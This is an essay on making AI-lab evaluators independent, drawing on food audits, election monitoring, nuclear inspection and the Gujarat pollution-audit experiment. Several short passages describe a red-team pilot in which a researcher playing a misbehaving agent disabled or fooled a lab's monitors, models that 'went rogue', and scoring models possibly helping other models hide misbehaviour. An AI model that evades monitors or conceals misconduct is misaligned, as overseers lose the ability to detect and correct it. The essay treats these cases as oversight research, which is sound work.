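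An EU team could enter an office in San Francisco only with the company's consent or under an agreement with the United States, and the present American administration prefers voluntary arrangements. The EU could instead close its market to the models of any developer that does not let the team in, as the Food and Drug Administration does with food from foreign plants that refuse inspection. This would give companies a reason to admit the team without giving European officials any power in the United States. It would work only if the EU were prepared to go without some of the best models, and if developers believed that it was.

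## Choosing and paying inspectors so that they stay independent

Inspectors with a firm right of entry may still have reasons to go easy on the host. The host may pay them, or may have picked them because they are lenient. They may have worked at the site so long that they have come to see things as its staff do. Inspectors can also be captured from outside the site, when a government that sponsors the inspections uses them for its own purposes. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing about the others. Paying inspectors from public funds, for instance, won't help much if the host still chooses them.

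### When the host pays

The Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut butter and paste to hundreds of food companies, some of which wanted proof that its factories were clean. The company hired a private auditor, AIB International, which rated its factory in Blakely, Georgia, "superior" in 2008. Within a year, salmonella in the company's products had made more than 700 people ill and may have killed nine. Federal inspectors then found mould and a leaking roof at Blakely, along with records showing that the company had shipped products after they tested positive for salmonella. Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the company's factories in 2002 and 2006, and decided not to buy both times.

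The comparison is a little unfair to AIB, since Nestlé's visits were earlier and one was to a different factory. And AIB's auditor specialized in fresh produce and reportedly did not know that peanuts readily carry salmonella. But Nestlé was going to put the peanuts in its own products, so it had a reason to send people who would inspect thoroughly, while the Peanut Corporation only needed a certificate.

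Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, paid for an audit in July 2011. After a visit of about four hours, the farm scored 96 out of 100, earning another "superior" rating. The auditor noticed that the farm washed its melons in water without disinfectant, but took off no points because federal guidance only recommended disinfectant. Within about a week, people began to fall ill from Listeria on the melons, and at least 33 died.

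Nobody has shown that either auditor took a bribe. But an auditing firm that depends on such fees has a reason to be lenient even without one, because it can lose the client by giving a low mark. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found the same tendency in records of nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories, where auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. Suppliers that pay may differ from the rest in other ways, so these records alone can't prove that payment caused the difference.

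### When the host chooses

When Azerbaijan joined the Council of Europe in 2001, it came under the scrutiny of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members are politicians from national parliaments who report on human rights and observe elections. Azerbaijan could not appoint these members, so it courted them with gifts, as the European Stability Initiative, a think tank, described in *Caviar Diplomacy* (2012). An Azerbaijani source told the think tank that the country's friends in the assembly received roughly half a kilogram of caviar at each of four sessions a year, as well as carpets and other presents. In January 2013 the assembly voted down a critical report on Azerbaijan's political prisoners by 125 votes to 79. Luca Volontè, an Italian who led one of the assembly's main political groups, had taken more than €2 million from Azerbaijani sources, and a Milan court convicted him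 of bribery in 2021.

Azerbaijan could also choose which other observers to invite. At its presidential election in October 2013, the OSCE's election office reported serious problems and rated the count negatively in 58% of the polling stations where it observed counting. Delegations from the Parliamentary Assembly and the European Parliament called the process around election day free, fair and transparent, and many of the dozens of smaller foreign groups gave similarly favorable verdicts. The government could then quote the verdict it preferred. Governments can get favorable verdicts this way without giving gifts. In Ukraine in 2004, observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a Russian-led association, endorsed a presidential run-off so fraudulent that Ukraine's supreme court annulled it.

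The International Weightlifting Federation used to run its own sport's drug tests and decide what to do about the results. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated the federation and reported in June 2020 that its records contained 40 positive tests on which it had not acted, some of them from gold and silver medallists. Its president, Tamás Aján, had collected doping fines in cash, and $10.4 million was unaccounted for. Aján denied wrongdoing, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for life in 2022. The officers who collected those samples and the laboratories that tested them had done their jobs, but a man with an interest in the sport's reputation controlled what was done about the results. The federation has since handed its testing to a separate body, the International Testing Agency, although it still pays for the work.

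### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, far less than the cost of taking the measurements, so many auditors were evidently not taking them.

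Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits, most of them textile factories, and randomly put 233 under new rules. The other 240 carried on as before. The experiment ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and the new rules changed four things:

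- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to use them.
- A central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots.
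- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, and 73% as just inside it. In the back-checks, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be compliant.

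Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's work under the two systems. The same firms reported more honestly when honesty no longer lost them business, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants at least once.

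The new rules were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each rule depends on the others. Side payments could easily undermine higher pay on its own, back-checks would do little while auditors still wanted a reputation for leniency, and random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the work. They also caution that the results may not hold in other sectors. Still, few inspection reforms have been tested this well, and in 2015 Gujarat made random assignment part of its regular audit scheme.

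### Familiarity and rotation

Inspectors can lose their independence even when the companies they inspect don't pay them. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks where they were stationed. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one employee recalled. These examiners had public salaries and statutory powers. Amodei has cited bank supervision as a model for embedded evaluators, so AI companies that adopt it would copy this weakness along with its strengths.

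The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied inspections of Florida restaurants between 2003 and 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors on their second visit. The gap was wider if the previous inspector had been there many times. Part of it arose because inspectors differ in strictness and in what they look for, so a new inspector reports things that the last one ignored. The rest arose because inspectors notice more on their first visit to a restaurant. Short and colleagues also found that factory auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before.

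Unlike the Gujarat experiment, neither study compared randomly assigned groups, but they found similar results in very different industries. They suggest that a modest amount of rotation would help in most places. Rotation was not enough to make auditors independent under Gujarat's old system, which already required plants to change audit firms after three years. The plant chose the next firm, so every auditor still had a reason to be known as lenient.

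Rotating inspectors also means losing their knowledge of the site. That loss matters more in a nuclear plant, where an inspector may need months to learn what normal looks like, than in a restaurant kitchen. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at most plants and generally moves each one after seven years. If their terms are staggered, someone always knows the site. AI labs are more like nuclear plants in this respect, since knowing Anthropic's infrastructure helped METR find flaws in the company's monitoring. Short and colleagues also found that less experienced and less trained teams reported fewer violations. Replacing a whole team every year could easily do more harm than the familiarity it prevents.

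### When a government uses the inspectors

In Iraq, UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments, which kept paying them. It also relied on those governments for intelligence. From 1996 its inspectors carried eavesdropping equipment to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons and documents. In 1998 the United States took over much of the listening and decided what to pass back to the UN. Without telling UNSCOM, American intelligence had also hidden its own equipment in the relay system for the commission's monitoring cameras and used it to listen to the Iraqi military.

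American newspapers revealed most of this in early 1999, just after the December air strikes, which had also hit the security organisations that protected Saddam Hussein. Iraq had complained about spies for years, usually as an excuse for obstruction, and the revelations supported its complaint. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees paid out of Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give the inspectors intelligence but would get nothing in return except the reports that went to the whole Council. In early 2003 Blix told the Council that his inspectors had not found the weapons that the United States said Iraq had. This would have been harder to say if many of his staff had been on loan from the United States.

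The United States now has a similar problem with its own AI testers. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a November report by the Associated Press, CAISSI staff have been reporting informally to a White House office after being asked to. Officials often share information, and the White House has an obvious interest in what frontier models can do. It also has a stake in whether tests of the six AI companies' models turn out well, because it negotiated the accord with those companies and prefers such pledges to regulation. An informal reporting line is worse than a formal one because outsiders can't see what instructions pass along it.

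There is no public evidence that the White House has changed any result. But waiting for such evidence would be a mistake, because developers will decide how much to show the centre's staff based on where they think the information goes. Iraq treated UNSCOM the same way, and it had some good reasons. Blix's rule would be a sensible start. The White House could receive finished reports at the same time as other authorised readers, and the centre could record every contact about a test in progress. A fixed-term director whom the president could not dismiss over an unwelcome finding would further protect the staff.

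Evaluators outside government can also receive government money. METR receives donations from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small part of its income from a contract to assist the European AI Office. The amounts are unlikely to influence METR's judgment. But a company facing an EU fine might still ask whether what it shows METR could reach the officials who enforce the AI Act, so the company and METR should settle this in their contract.

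### Who pays the evaluators inside AI labs

Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under very different financial arrangements. On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator that will try to break its newest models and test its safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code.

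That last fact may matter more than the fee. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate. Accenture will earn a lot of money from Anthropic and already uses its product on a huge scale, so it is hard to see how it meets that standard. Unlike most food auditors, Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the staff who run the contract may still worry about losing it. Accounting firms have had similar conflicts of interest. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. After both companies collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit.

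METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. Transluce also takes no payment for its six weeks at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides workspace and devices.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that evaluators should receive a fair market price, at least until the field finds a better mechanism. Apollo refuses work whose payment depends on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. This position is defensible because free evaluation depends on donors' goodwill, and a field that relies on donors will stay small. But a ban on result-dependent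 fees would not have been enough to make auditors in Gujarat independent under the old rules, because they knew that plant managers who were unhappy with an audit would not hire them again.

OpenAI has reasons to want credible evaluators. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives building trust in its tests as one purpose of inviting outsiders, and a captured evaluator would add little trust. This incentive lasts only while the audience can tell a good evaluator from a bad one. Most of the Peanut Corporation's customers could not tell, and the exceptions were the few that sent their own people.

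### Shares, job offers and future access

Conflict-of-interest rules work best when the concern is evaluators owning shares in developers. Anthropic bars its evaluators from holding equity in the company, and Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer. The rules work less well when a developer invests in an evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour but doesn't remove the concern about its independence.

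Job offers are a more common temptation, since frontier developers are the obvious next employers for anyone good at evaluating their models. Many evaluators follow a voluntary standard called AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Its employment check covers whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman notes that someone who left the developer last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic this autumn was discussing a job there. METR disclosed the talks in its report, but the entry on simultaneous employment was still "No".

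METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but it should also have taken that person off the assessment. It is a crime for a US federal official to take part in official decisions that affect a company while negotiating for a job there. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that an offshore oil inspector had inspected one company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with it, and had recorded no violations.

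Cooling-off periods can apply before and after an engagement. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving before they can join a bank they supervised. Scientific journals look at past interests, and Bak-Coleman cites one that counts any relevant interest from the previous 48 months. OpenAI includes cool-off periods and conflict disclosures in its protocols for embedded assessors. A long ban in both directions would make it hard to find good AI inspectors, because former lab employees know where to look and few other people have their knowledge. A one-year ban on joining the developer after an assessment still seems worthwhile. For former employees of the developer who become inspectors, it would usually be enough to keep them away from their old team's work and to disclose the history.

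Future access is harder to regulate. An evaluator's wish to be invited back puts pressure on its judgment, and AEF-1 has no remedy for this. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI is an example. OpenAI approves each team member beforehand and can screen for security and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable. But it also controls any further access, and the two have not settled the details of next year's larger assessment, so Transluce has to judge OpenAI's tests while negotiating its next visit. Transluce has reduced this pressure by reserving the right to publish which access it requested and which OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Agreeing on the follow-up before the pilot began would have removed more of the pressure.

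### The dispute over METR

Gyges argues that ties of this kind disqualify METR. METR discloses its staff's social ties, and also that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges says an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would have to step aside, and that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from Anthropic altogether. The free tokens are worth millions of dollars, so refusing cash does not make METR financially independent.

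Gyges also points to METR's donors. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI safety, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the organisation that METR grew out of. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has also received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute, that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces similar links among other evaluators and asks how people would react if investors in oil companies had funded the organisations that inspect those companies.

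METR's funding is more varied than this account suggests. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. With that much money, it can afford to offend a funder. It could also buy at least some of its tokens, and should, because Gyges's objection about tokens is the easiest to remove.

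METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic's August risk report covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research too far. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic could have left that out. The disagreement was fairly easy to voice, however, since both sides agreed on the overall level of risk and Anthropic did not have to withdraw a model.

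The social ties are the hardest objection to answer. METR discloses them, and the test in its conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. But disclosure helps readers less than one might hope. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the guess was too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they gave even more inflated advice, and the guessers did not correct for it enough. A guessing game is very different from a safety assessment, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem.

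Gyges's accounting standard works because there are many thousands of accountants, so a firm can nearly always find one who has never met the client. Few people can red-team a frontier lab's monitoring, and many of them have worked together or shared an office. Excluding everyone with a friend at Anthropic might leave an independent team that is unable to find problems. A better rule would exclude people with close ties to the lab's staff, such as partners, housemates and recent colleagues, and require every team to include at least one person from outside this community. METR could also have an accounting firm publicly review its conflicts of interest, as Gyges suggests.

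The problem will get worse with time. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published eight reviews, tests and assessments of Anthropic's models or systems. Anthropic would lose much of what METR's staff have learned if it replaced them now, and neither organization has announced a limit on how long the same evaluators may stay.

### Can anyone assign the evaluators?

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its June 2026 proposal for US legislation, would require frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. The standards would give a public body grounds to rate evaluators and reject weak ones, and outside funding would bring the system closer to Gujarat's central pool. But in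 the published summary, the developer still engages the evaluator. Gujarat also had certified auditors under its old rules, and the plants picked the lenient ones. A stronger law would let the body that rates evaluators also assign them.

Random assignment is the obvious method, and the obvious objection is that there are too few evaluators. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and they are not interchangeable; few other evaluators could do Goodfire's work, for example. For many assessments, only two or three organisations might qualify, and conflicts of interest could rule out one of them. With three to draw from, a developer would have a one in three chance of getting the same evaluator twice in a row.

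Assignment would help even if the pool had only two evaluators, because most of its benefit comes from taking the choice away from the host, so that an evaluator gains nothing from a reputation for leniency. Assigning evaluators at random also protects against lobbying, because nobody decides who gets picked. In a small pool, evaluators and developers would still get to know one another, so assignment would still need limits on tenure and rules on job offers.

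The severe shortage of evaluators is a more serious obstacle to assigning inspectors by lottery. An assignment is useless if the organisation drawn has no staff free, and a national lottery introduced suddenly could send biologists to examine monitoring software. For now, an assigning body could match organisations to subjects by hand and use a lottery only where at least two are qualified for the same subject.

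Random back-checks could start sooner, since a second team would only have to repeat a fraction of the work. In Gujarat, rechecking one reading in five was enough when combined with the prospect of lower pay. A developer can save a copy of a model so that the second team tests exactly the same thing, whereas a factory's emissions may change within days. Back-checks suit questions with a clear answer, such as whether an agent can get past a monitor. They would help much less with judging how fast AI is speeding up research, because two honest teams could disagree and nobody could tell which deserved the bonus.

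A levy on developers, proportional to their spending on computing, could pay for all this, with the assigning body setting the fees. No such fund exists, and the six companies in the White House accord will each choose their own auditors this month. Next year they could agree to pay into a common fund and let someone else draw the auditors' names. A company that has already said pooled funding would be better could make the first payment.

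## Staffing and funding the inspectorate

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can bar a foreign food plant from the US market for refusing an inspection, but it visits very few of these plants. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 required the agency to inspect at least 600 of them in the first year and to double the number each year for five years, which brought the annual target to 19,200. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Food Safety* (2025) that the FDA averaged 917 a year between 2018 and 2023, about 5% of the target. More than 100,000 foreign plants have registered to sell food in the United States, so at that pace the FDA would need over a century to visit each of them once.

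The FDA also inspected too few domestic plants. The law calls for a visit every three years to high-risk plants and every five years to the rest, but GAO found that the agency had missed its inspection targets every year since 2018. The pandemic explains part of this, but GAO also blamed a lasting shortage of investigators. In July 2024 the FDA had 432 investigators, about a tenth below its staffing ceiling, and a new one can need two years of training. Even a large budget increase would therefore take a couple of years to produce many more inspections.

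In March 2025 the government announced that it would cut 3,500 FDA jobs but said it would spare inspectors. The cuts included many of the people who booked the inspectors' travel and handled their paperwork, so inspectors had to do more of that work themselves. In an analysis published that November, ProPublica found that inspections of foreign food plants were at their lowest level in years, excluding the pandemic. The FDA's legal powers had not changed. More visits don't always solve the problem, though. Inspectors recorded dozens of violations at the Boar's Head meat plant in Virginia before a deadly outbreak in 2024.

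### Nuclear inspectors and election observers

The IAEA has had to check more nuclear material with roughly the same money. The amount of material it checks grew by about a quarter in the decade after 2010. Its regular budget for safeguards is about €150 million a year, and for most of the past four decades its members have allowed little growth beyond inflation. The United States is responsible for about a quarter of the agency's regular budget and often pays late. A few hundred inspectors spend around 14,000 days a year in the field, covering some 1,300 plants and other locations in more than 180 countries. When Iran accepted extra inspections under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA put the cost at about €9 million a year and relied partly on donations.

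The agency has coped by using equipment in place of people. It has more than a thousand surveillance cameras in nuclear plants, along with electronic seals that record when someone opens them, and some of this equipment sends data straight to Vienna. Unlike inspectors, cameras can work day and night and don't need visas. But they can replace inspectors only while the host country allows them to stay. Iran removed 27 cameras in June 2022, and occasional visits could not replace a continuous recording.

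Election observers have far more places to cover. For Nigeria's 2023 election, the European Union sent about 110 observers to a country with more than 176,000 polling units. Yiaga Africa, a Nigerian citizens' group, sent over 3,800, most of them to a random sample of about 1,500 units, and used the counts posted there to estimate the result. In two states, Imo and Rivers, the official presidential result did not fit its estimates. A few thousand people can check a whole country this way, but somebody has to train them and pay for their travel. The United States paid for part of Yiaga Africa's work through the National Democratic Institute, a nonprofit that supports observers around the world.

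In early 2025 the American government cancelled more than 80% of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID. The National Democratic Institute and its Republican counterpart laid off or furloughed most of their staff, and citizens' groups that relied on American grants had to find other donors or field fewer observers. The OSCE could not easily make up the difference, because its members went years after 2021 without agreeing on a budget and its election office borrows most of its observers from governments. The cuts to citizens' groups may do more damage than the absence of a foreign mission, because the large domestic groups can test an official count, which is usually beyond a foreign mission of a hundred people.

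### Why tired inspectors find less

An understaffed inspectorate can try to keep up by giving each inspector more visits. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) shows how this affects the visits. Ibanez and Toffel analysed 12,017 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey by 86 inspectors between 2012 and 2016. The records gave the time of each inspection, so they could work out how long an inspector had already been inspecting that day and which business the inspector had just visited.

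Each hour an inspector had already spent inspecting that day reduced the number of violations they cited at the next business by about 3.7%, or roughly 14% after four hours. Inspectors also cited about 5% fewer violations when a visit might run past their usual finishing time. Tiredness probably explains much of the hourly decline, while the end-of-day drop seems to come more from wanting to get home.

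Inspectors also cited more violations if the last business they had inspected did badly or had got worse since its own previous inspection. Deterioration there affected their next inspection more than improvement did. One restaurant's results can't make the next one dirtier, so the difference must come from how hard the inspector looked.

Ibanez and Toffel estimated that inspectors would cite 11% more violations if schedulers could remove the two time-of-day effects and double the extra alertness that follows an inspection with many violations. Nationally, that would be roughly 240,000 more violations a year in the United States. This figure is only a rough guide, because it assumes that other inspectors behave like the 86 in the study, and the schedules were not assigned at random. But the pattern is believable, and the remedies are inexpensive. A manager can limit the hours an inspector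 spends on site each day and schedule the riskiest business first.

Overload therefore reduces the chance of detection in two ways. Some sites get no visit, and others get a less attentive inspector. The second is harder to notice because the agency's statistics record a completed inspection however attentive the inspector was, and the site may get a clean report it doesn't deserve.

AI evaluators work to deadlines. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days with a new model before its release, down from weeks. Charnock and colleagues warn that a fixed end date may discourage evaluators from following up an unexpected finding, since doing so could delay their planned work. Restaurant inspectors have much the same incentive to overlook violations near the end of the workday.

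### Person-days inside AI labs

The engagements of 2026 are easier to compare in person-days, where one person-day is one evaluator working for one day. The figures below are based on full-time work and a five-day week, so most are upper limits. Figures for year-long work are based on 220 working days.

| Inspection | People | Time | Person-days on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | 1 | 3 weeks | 15 |
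| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer | 3 | 6 days | Up to 18 |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | 6 | No announced end | Up to 1,320 a year |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Up to about 510 |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Not announced | 6 weeks | Up to 30 for each person |
| Resident inspectors at a US nuclear plant | At least 2 | All year | At least 440 a year |

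One researcher achieved a lot in the 15 days of the March pilot. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher played a misbehaving AI agent and disabled or fooled the existing monitors "with modest effort". The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which resemble a real agent's written reasoning. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat. One person was enough because the question was narrow and the researcher could test the answer directly.

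Reading records takes far longer. One person would need about 73 eight-hour days to read the 70,000 messages from the Hugging Face incident at 30 seconds each, while the three investigators had at most 18 person-days on site. The 73-day estimate excludes the transcripts of what the agents did, which are much longer than the messages.

If METR's six people stay at Anthropic full-time, they will work as many days a year as the resident inspectors at three nuclear plants. This is less generous than it sounds, because a reactor changes little from year to year and a resident's knowledge stays useful for the whole posting. Charnock and colleagues point out that AI developers, by contrast, frequently deploy new models internally, give them more tools and change how they monitor them. The researchers conclude that continuous assessment is probably warranted already. Nuclear residents can also call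 in specialists from the regulator's regional offices, whereas an AI evaluator who needs a specialist may have to borrow one from another small nonprofit.

More inspection days would not settle every question. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that researchers at both organizations remained very unsure how to combine it. A bigger team might have collected more evidence of the same kind without being any surer what it meant.

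### Hiring people whom the labs also want

Pay is part of the staffing problem. According to the research group Epoch AI, labs pay their best researchers so much for two reasons. One person's improvement to a model can reach almost a billion users, and because computing power limits the number of experiments, two fairly good researchers can't replace one who knows which experiments to run. An inspectorate earns nothing from a good finding, so it has no comparable revenue to fund salaries.

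In 2025 the standard US federal pay scale went up to about $195,000, and the UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at up to £145,000. Anthropic advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. Governments can narrow the gap. Congress, for example, has let federal bank regulators set their own pay scales since 1989, partly to help them compete with banks for staff.

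Whether inspectors need to match the labs' best people depends on the task. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team and can't audit a role it doesn't cover. That standard is too strict for many inspections. METR's pilot needed one person who understood monitoring software, and a bank examiner doesn't need to be a trader. It fits inspections of model training better. Charnock and colleagues think that judging whether today's alignment methods will still work on stronger models may take expertise comparable to that of senior alignment researchers, and frontier developers employ many of the people who have it.

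Government institutes vary widely in size. In 2025 the British institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The American centre's predecessor started with a $10 million appropriation in 2024. The European AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025 to oversee the whole AI Act, and only some of them worked on the safety of frontier models. It also put about €9 million of technical AI safety work out to tender. The Commission's new right to demand deep access to models is of little use unless the AI Office has staff who know how to use it. Buying in expertise is a sensible way to start, but the AI Office still needs enough specialists of its own to judge the contractors' work.

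Outside government, money seems to be less of a constraint than people. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. They struggle to build new tests quickly enough, read all of developers' safety claims and carry out every assessment that companies and governments request. Yet if an evaluator costs $500,000 a year in salary and overheads, METR's $71 million in recent commitments would pay for about 140 person-years.

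Inspectors are harder to find and train than to fund. METR's hires this spring included graduates of top PhD programmes, contractors who went full-time and an experienced chief operating officer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists rapid growth in the number of capable auditors as one of five conditions for auditing to work. Charnock and colleagues expect some of the evaluators who move into labs to come from research and from testing models before release, so an embedded programme could weaken the checks that already exist.

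### Computing power and AI assistants

A food inspector's equipment costs little next to the inspector's salary, but the computing power that AI evaluators need can easily cost more than the evaluators do. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's API. That is more than $20,000 for each person-day on site, although the investigators also worked on their report between visits.

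Larger tests of models' hacking skills are also becoming too expensive to build because they use so much computing, according to Axios. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says evaluators of AI agents need to test a model together with the software around it, because that software can let a weak model outperform a stronger one. She says this testing remains expensive.

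The developer being inspected often supplies the computing power, as OpenAI does for Transluce's pilot. This is reasonable, since the models run on OpenAI's hardware, but a developer that controls the supply can slow an assessment down without refusing anything. The contract should therefore guarantee a minimum amount of computing power and access fast enough to use it, and evaluators should not have to justify each test to the developer.

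Much of the computing used in the investigation at OpenAI went to AI agents that helped read the records. The agents were often unreliable, and the investigators warned that depending on them could weaken the investigation. An unreliable assistant is worse for an inspector than for most users. A person can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the original, but if the assistant wrongly reports that a transcript is harmless, nobody may ever open it again.

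Credits for OpenAI's API also create a conflict of interest, because they pay for OpenAI's models, so the investigators were using some of the company's models to examine the conduct of others. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar worry inside the labs, where developers use models to score other models during training. The scoring models can be fooled, and Anthropic has warned that they might help the models they score to hide misbehaviour. Nothing suggests that this happened in the Hugging Face investigation. It would still be wise to have models from at least two developers read the same records and to send every disagreement to a person.

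People should also read a random sample of the messages the assistants pass as harmless. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed messages are harmful. This helps catch a careless assistant, but 1% of 70,000 messages is 700, and a single message might contain the plan that matters. Evaluators can better estimate what their assistants miss by planting examples of known misconduct in a copy of the records and counting how many the assistants find. Even with these checks, the assistants aren't trustworthy enough to clear a company without human readers, but they are already good enough to choose what those readers look at first.

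### What makes AI labs easier to staff

An AI inspectorate's biggest advantage is the small number of frontier developers. Six companies signed the White House accord, and adding the leading Chinese developers would bring the total to perhaps a dozen. The FDA, by contrast, oversees more than 100,000 foreign plants.

By a rough calculation, an adequate inspectorate could need only 72 people, fewer than the 100-plus resident inspectors the United States already has at its nuclear plants. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to cover at least three subjects: how a developer monitors its agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models are aligned. Two resident evaluators for each subject at each of the six companies would make 36 people, and doubling that would allow for rotation, back-checks and specialists outside the labs. At $500,000 each, the 72 evaluators would cost $36 million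 a year. If they used computing at even a tenth of the rate of the Hugging Face investigation, that would add about another $36 million a year.

These sums are tiny for companies of this size and affordable for a government. Hiring would be harder, because perhaps half of the 72 staff would need skills that the labs are also bidding for. Restricting the staff to a few subjects would also leave gaps, such as the security of model weights.

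Digital records also help. A slaughterhouse inspector can look at only one carcass at a time, but an evaluator with the right permissions can search every entry in a database. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing, including the hours used and details such as the type of work. A small team could then check the whole company's activity against its promises, which no food inspectorate can do.

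The search depends on the accuracy of the log. Dean and Larsen themselves argue that a basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit its loopholes. They think extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even with those incentives. That would be impressive accuracy, but 6% of a frontier developer's computing is still enough for a great deal of research. The extra measures would also need people to run them, so the records would reduce the need for staff but not eliminate it.

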